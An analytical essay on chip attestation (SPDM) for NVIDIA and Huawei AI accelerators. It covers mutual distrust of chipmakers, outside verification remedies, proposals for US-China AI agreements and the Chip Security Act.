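Suppose an American company wants to protect a model on Huawei Ascend processors in a data centre abroad. Its verifier might receive SPDM evidence with a certificate chain leading to Huawei's root, and every measurement might match Huawei's reference values. This would be good evidence that the local operator had not replaced the firmware. It would not rule out that Huawei had built in a hidden function, or that the Chinese government had asked for one. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to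 assist state intelligence work.

A Chinese verifier checking NVIDIA chips has a similar problem, because the chips' certificates lead to NVIDIA's own root. The US government has also tried to compel a company to make special software. In 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI get past the security of a locked iPhone, which would have required software signed by Apple. Apple fought the order publicly, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A chipmaker might not be able to contest a secret order as publicly.

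The two governments' powers may differ a great deal, and so may the companies' chances of resisting them. These differences affect how likely deception is, but the verifier cannot measure them through SPDM.

China raised this problem publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Its announcement included no technical evidence of a backdoor.

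NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that such features would give hackers weaknesses to exploit, and gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip designed to give the government access.

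Attestation could not have settled the dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip. A successful check would have shown that the chip was running firmware NVIDIA approved, but the Chinese regulator suspected NVIDIA itself of approving or building in something harmful. A valid signature from the chip would not make NVIDIA's denial any more believable, though its strong commercial reasons to tell the truth do, since it could lose customers worldwide if a backdoor were found.

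NVIDIA's attestation services could also make Chinese customers dependent on NVIDIA. The company, or the US government acting through it, could revoke the certificates of genuine chips so that they fail attestation. The chips would still compute, but a key server that required successful attestation would stop releasing keys to them. Customers could store the reference values themselves, but if they ignored revocations, they could accept attestations signed with stolen keys.

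### What outside checks can add

The table rates five possible remedies against each kind of deception. The ratings are inferred from how the remedies work and assume each remedy works as intended.

| Remedy | Fake devices | Copied keys | Misleading firmware | False measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second certifying authority | Yes | If the chip makes a new key | If the authority inspects the firmware | No |
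| Open root-of-trust design | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Inspection of sampled chips | No | No | No | Partly |
| Public logs of firmware and keys | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Independent measuring devices | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

**A second certifying authority**, such as a laboratory with its own certificate in one of the chip's spare slots, would let the verifier require two valid certificate chains. Neither the maker nor the laboratory could then introduce a fake device alone, as long as the laboratory had handled each chip itself. The laboratory would still have to assume the chip had no hidden command for reading out its keys.

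SPDM would also need strict rules for installing certificates. Cremers and colleagues found no restriction in version 1.2 on who may install which certificates, and recommended that devices refuse remote installation by default. DMTF (2025) has since published a specification that lets a device check whether a caller has permission to use a protected function. This could solve much of the problem once makers adopt it.

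**Open root-of-trust designs** let outsiders inspect the circuits that hold keys and take measurements. Examples include OpenTitan and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started and which chipmakers can build into larger chips. If Huawei and NVIDIA used the same open design, experts in China and the United States could check it for hidden commands that read keys and for logic that falsifies measurements.

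The verifier would still have to assume that the factory built the published design and did not copy the keys. The rest of the accelerator's design would probably remain secret, and a hidden circuit there might change the firmware after the root of trust had measured it. A fully open accelerator is a long way off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that open-source processors are far slower than leading AI hardware.

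Inspecting a sample of chips could show whether the factory followed the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the code that describes its circuits, but lists this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

Sampling works much better against widespread changes than against targeted ones. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a large shipment has an altered circuit, and that inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability $d$. If they choose $n$ chips at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is

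$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors never miss an alteration, 300 inspections give a 95% chance of finding one. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance falls to 78%. But if the maker altered a single chip in a shipment of 10,000, 300 perfect inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it.

The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves, and they need the true design for comparison. Neither Huawei nor NVIDIA is likely to share its design willingly, and US export controls would very likely prevent NVIDIA from giving its design to a Chinese laboratory without a licence. Even a perfect scan would not reveal that a key had been copied, because the copy is kept outside the scanned chip.

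Different companies may design an accelerator, manufacture its main chip and supply its memory, so an honest designer could certify a chip that another company had altered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that would all have to be free of suspicion.

Public logs would make it harder for a maker to treat one customer differently from the rest. The maker would enter each firmware release and certified key in a record that anyone can search but nobody can change unnoticed, and verifiers would reject anything missing from it. Web browsers already use similar logs for website certificates.

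Such a log usually arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. To prove an entry is present, the log's operator supplies about $\log_2 N$ hashes for a log of $N$ entries, or about 20 for a log of a million keys. The verifier combines these with the entry and checks that the result equals the published hash at the top of the tree. Outside observers must also compare the top hashes they receive, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

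A firmware log would expose a secret version made for one target, and a key log might show that a maker had certified more keys than it had sold chips. But the key log would not reveal a copied key, because the copy matches a legitimate entry. If every customer's firmware contained the same hidden function, a firmware log would help only if somebody examined the code. Ideally, outsiders could compile the source code and get the logged hash.

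Britain's experience with Huawei's network equipment suggests that this last step is difficult. Huawei funded a centre in England where specialists examined the company's source code under the supervision of a board led by British officials. In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because it was hard to confirm that the inspected code matched the software in use.

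**Independent measuring devices** do not rely on the maker's keys. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that record physical signs of activity, such as power use, and devices that copy the data passing between chips. Analysts could compare these records with the work the operator claims to be doing. A fake accelerator would have to produce believable traffic and power use as well as a valid signature, and a hidden function might be detected if it sent unexpected data.

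Some of these devices could be added to existing accelerators, which is a major advantage over a new root of trust. They are also simpler than an accelerator, so it would be more realistic for two rival countries to inspect them together. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until research makes substantial progress. Both sides would also need a computer they trusted to analyse the results, and a small change in firmware might not visibly affect traffic or power.

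*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that times how long different parts of an NVIDIA GPU take to reach different regions of its memory. The timing pattern helps a customer tell whether they are still using the same physical chip and whether it belongs to the advertised class. The test needs no extra equipment, special access or key from NVIDIA.

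A laboratory could record this pattern when it certifies a chip, and customers could later compare it with their own measurements. A mismatch might expose a copied key in use on a different accelerator. But the test runs on the suspect chip, so a maker that controls the chip's clock and firmware might also be able to falsify the timings. The test identifies hardware, not firmware. An Ascend version would need a new program because the existing one uses NVIDIA's CUDA software.

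## Proposals for and against a common format

Researchers studying AI agreements between rival states focus on secure hardware, inspections and outside monitoring, and some also call for shared standards. The US Congress is close to passing a bill that would require security mechanisms for exported AI chips. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, and chipmakers could comply without sharing a format.

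### Studies of AI agreements

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the most direct request for shared standards. It recommends that governments support interoperable verification standards and write their domestic AI rules to fit them. Companies might help, because they could then follow compatible rules in every country where they do business. The recommendation covers verification in general, and device attestation is only one part of that. The report cites DICE, the TCG specification that Huawei says its Ascend processors support, as an existing way to give each chip an identity.

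Suppose two states agree to test every large AI model for dangerous abilities, but neither will show its models to the other. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. Each state trains its models on chips that support confidential computing. The chips sign hashes of the code, the data and the finished model.
2. The state later sends encrypted copies of these files to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected.
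3. Computers there recalculate the hashes. A match shows that the files are the ones the chips used.
4. The computers run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

In a second version, network equipment rather than the AI chips produces the hashes. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

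If one state used NVIDIA chips and the other used Huawei's, a common format would help the verifier read the signed statements from step 1. But SPDM's standard measurements describe firmware and settings, not training data or models. Even if every chip supported SPDM, the states would have to define their own statements about training data and models.

Other proposals assume that the two sides' hardware is compatible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to act as a trusted third party between states. One agreement outlined in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would ideally include every state able to make AI chips. The participants would add the mechanism to a large share of their data-centre chips and use it to check one another. They could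 hardly do this without being able to read one another's evidence, so the proposal implies a common format or a set of translators.

For monitoring devices outside the AI chip, a RAND study by Baker and colleagues goes further and suggests that all parties use the same simple, open-source designs, perhaps developed jointly. Identical devices would produce evidence in the same format, so the states would not need a separate standard for it.

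The RAND study also offers a partial solution for cases where the verifier distrusts the maker supplying the reference values. The two sides could jointly emulate a correct start-up inside a protected computing environment and record the resulting measurements. This would give the verifier reference values without revealing the other side's private code. The verifier would still need a reason to trust the hardware running the emulation, and the method would not detect a chip that misreports its firmware.

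Some verification needs no format. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares on-chip mechanisms for tracking AI chips with physical inspections, which states could start immediately if they gave inspectors access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced that study, later published *Summary* (2026), which covers ways to establish where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. The earlier study considers states that might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. A well-designed message format alone offers little protection against such states.

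### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have had the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for chip security mechanisms, which might have led to a common format for American chips. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) required a covered chip to have a mechanism that permits location verification before it could be exported.

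The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had become more urgent after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro a week earlier with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

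*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition of a chip security mechanism. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and could pick a mechanism that uses SPDM, but the definition does not require one.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" among the options. The phrase presumably means statements made by a company, not signed evidence from a chip.

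The strictest option is closer to device attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with a protected key, and the server measures the time $t$ until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so with $c$ for the speed of light the distance $d$ to the chip is at most

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if a smuggler copies the key, because a computer near the server could then answer for a chip on another continent.

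The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and that negotiators expected to release the full defence package within days. If the committee's one-year deadline survives and Congress passes the bill in December, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

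China's government objects to all three bills, mainly on trade grounds. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its reaction in July. The Chinese internet regulator's complaint about the H20 a year earlier is a better guide to how Beijing might see attestation, because it concerned features for locating chips and shutting them down.

### Groundwork for a later agreement

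Harack and colleagues want states and companies to prepare for verification before any agreement exists. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let the two countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. Neither makes this case for SPDM in particular, so the argument below is inferred from theirs.

Chips take years to design and replace, while the political will for an agreement can appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to fairly quick international cooperation. After a comparable AI disaster, negotiators would have to work with whatever evidence existing chips could produce. Arms control offers a precedent for starting early, as engineers began developing the equipment that checked missiles leaving a Soviet plant years before the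 United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF treaty in 1987.

A common format also reduces duplicated work. If $m$ chipmakers each have a private format and $v$ organisations each write their own verifier, they need up to $mv$ pieces of translation software. With a common format, each party writes one piece, so the total is $m + v$. For six chipmakers and five verifiers, this is 11 pieces instead of 30. The real saving would be smaller, because SPDM lets each maker number its own measurements and someone has to describe them.

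The extra cost is low because the reference code is free and Huawei, Alibaba and NVIDIA already pay for DMTF membership. US export rules also allow the discussions.

Work on a common format would be useful even if no agreement is ever reached, or if an agreement relies on outside monitors instead of AI chips. Customers who use several makers' accelerators could check them with one program. Outside monitors also have to prove their identity and which firmware they run, and they could use SPDM because it was written for hardware components in general.

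A more worrying objection is that a common format could make weak evidence look strong. A successful result from a Huawei chip would look like one from an NVIDIA chip, although an American verifier might have much less reason to believe it. Verifiers could reduce this risk by stating in every result who supplied the trust anchor and the reference values, but officials who see only a summary might still miss the difference.

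### Limiting listed firms' participation

The case for keeping listed firms out of attestation work is also an inference, drawn from BIS's warning about state-backed companies in standards bodies. The lawmakers behind the three chip bills want to cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them, but the bills do not cover participation in DMTF meetings.

Attestation is more sensitive than most standards work because a flaw can affect every product that uses the protocol. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had promoted a random number generator with a probable backdoor, which was part of a US federal standard at the time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology later withdrew it. Someone who wanted to weaken SPDM could propose a harmless-looking optional feature that is dangerous only when combined with another.

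Advance warning of security flaws may be a bigger risk. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. If a Chinese member of DMTF used libspdm and learned of a flaw in it before the flaw was made public, the member might have to tell the ministry before other companies had a patch. The ministry could pass the information to China's intelligence services.

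Shared standards may also help listed firms commercially. An Ascend processor that worked with the verifiers that customers already use would be easier to sell abroad, where it competes with American accelerators.

Opponents of exclusion respond to the argument about sales by saying that exclusion would not stop Huawei from using SPDM, because the specification is public, and that it would undo what BIS meant to achieve by exempting standards work.

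Excluding Chinese companies is also a poor defence against deliberate weaknesses. The most serious known flaw in SPDM appeared in versions with no Huawei engineer among the credited contributors, and academic researchers found it with a proof tool. Public drafts and regular formal analysis would protect users from an agent of any government, including one working for an American company.

The vulnerability problem is harder to dismiss, but it calls for a narrower remedy. DMTF could send early warnings only to a small response team and still let every member help write the specification. Chinese products would then get patches later than others, and their makers would have reason to complain, but this seems a better compromise than excluding them from the drafting.

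### Spending the effort elsewhere

Some of the same studies support the view that message formats are a minor problem. Baker and colleagues write that checking firmware remotely is relatively straightforward if the hardware is secure. Their list of selected research challenges includes comparing a scanned chip with its design, building network monitors and detecting faked training records, but not creating a common message format. They do not argue against a common format, so the view that formats are a minor problem is inferred from their priorities.

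A shared format could not repair security flaws in the chips themselves. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. If security flaws made existing AI chips useless for verification, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack and colleagues prefer separate verification hardware to new features on AI chips for a related reason. New features might need the active participation of NVIDIA and Huawei, and chips with those features would take years to make up a large part of the world's supply. Simple devices outside the chips might take only months of concentrated work, and rival states could build them together in older, less secretive factories. Harack and colleagues do value the confidential-computing features of existing chips.

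Oversight also has to come from someone other than the party being inspected. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external verification. The same reasoning applies to a chipmaker that supplies the key, the firmware and the reference values, whatever format its chips use.

Defenders of a common format can answer that secure hardware will eventually need one, because an outside verifier can't use evidence sent in a secret format, however secure the chip is. Outside devices also take time to install, and inspections can be evaded. Rehman notes, in discussing the Chip Security Act, that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

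Standards work mostly needs different people and money from work on hardware security and outside monitoring. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, and expected a programme announced in 2025 to provide between $2 million and $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Money this scarce should go to hardware security and outside monitoring, while standards work can rely on engineers whom chipmakers and server companies already employ. The argument for putting security and monitoring first is therefore convincing as advice to research funders, but it gives DMTF's members little reason to stop their standards work.

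### Commercial reasons to adopt or avoid it

Chinese cloud companies may have the best commercial reason to want a common format. Their data centres can contain NVIDIA accelerators made for the Chinese market alongside Huawei's or their own, and one verifier for all of these would simplify their work. Alibaba, which also designs accelerators, has a vote at DMTF. American cloud companies have less reason to ask for a common format because they generally do not buy Chinese accelerators.

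This incentive may weaken if Congress passes the chip bills. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Chinese data centres would keep their older NVIDIA chips but probably buy more domestic ones, and Huawei would gain customers who did not need evidence in a format foreigners could read.

Exports are a reason to adopt a common format. A Chinese server maker that sells machines with NVIDIA GPUs needs management software that can read SPDM evidence, regardless of its view of American standards. A customer in Southeast Asia or the Gulf who rents both American and Chinese accelerators might also prefer to use one verifier for both. If such customers made common evidence a condition of large contracts, Huawei would have a stronger reason to add SPDM to Ascend than any policy institute's recommendation.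 This is an inference from the market, and it could be that few customers would insist on common evidence.

NVIDIA has mixed incentives to support a common format. It already uses SPDM, so it has little to lose from supporting the protocol. But shared names for measurements and a shared way to check them would make it easier for a customer to replace an NVIDIA accelerator with a Huawei one. NVIDIA could reasonably answer that customers choose accelerators mainly for speed, software and supply, and that attestation would rarely decide a sale.

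Huawei might worry about relying on an American association, because it could lose its say in future versions if BIS narrowed the standards exemption. The company also has an interest in promoting UnifiedBus, where it can set the rules itself.

The dispute over the Chip Security Act gives some reason for caution about companies' technical objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and had nothing from NVIDIA in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. His account is not proof, but it fits a pattern in which firms may present commercial objections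 as technical ones.

Supporters of location checks think the checks could increase chip sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the US government could approve more exports if it could detect smuggling, and that broad restrictions push buyers towards Chinese chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also argues that the checks could help with compliance, because owners could show that nobody had diverted their chips.

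### The fear of remote control

Attestation can become a form of control when someone attaches a consequence to the result. Under a licensing scheme, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence. Before renewing the licence, the issuer can send the chip a nonce and check its signed reply. If the issuer refuses to renew it, the chip slows down or stops. A Chinese buyer of American accelerators would have good reason to fear such a system if an American company or agency issued the licences, as would an American buyer of Chinese accelerators if the issuer were Chinese.

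SPDM's measurement messages report a chip's condition and do not switch the chip off. Engineers in both countries can confirm this in the public specification, although the specification cannot rule out a hidden command elsewhere in the chip. Buyers can also demand to use their own verifier, so that no foreign server has to approve each start-up.

An international agreement could provide reports without giving a foreign government a veto. Harack and colleagues note that the state under inspection could run the licensing system itself, in a way the other side can observe. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a known group of that state's chips approves the licences while the verifier monitors the chips' communications. The verifier would learn of each approval but could not withhold it.

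Another fear is that location checks could reveal where a country's military keeps its computers. Harack and colleagues suggest that less precise locations might help. A state could instead take public responsibility for sensitive chips without disclosing their exact locations, and account for them through inspections and other checks.
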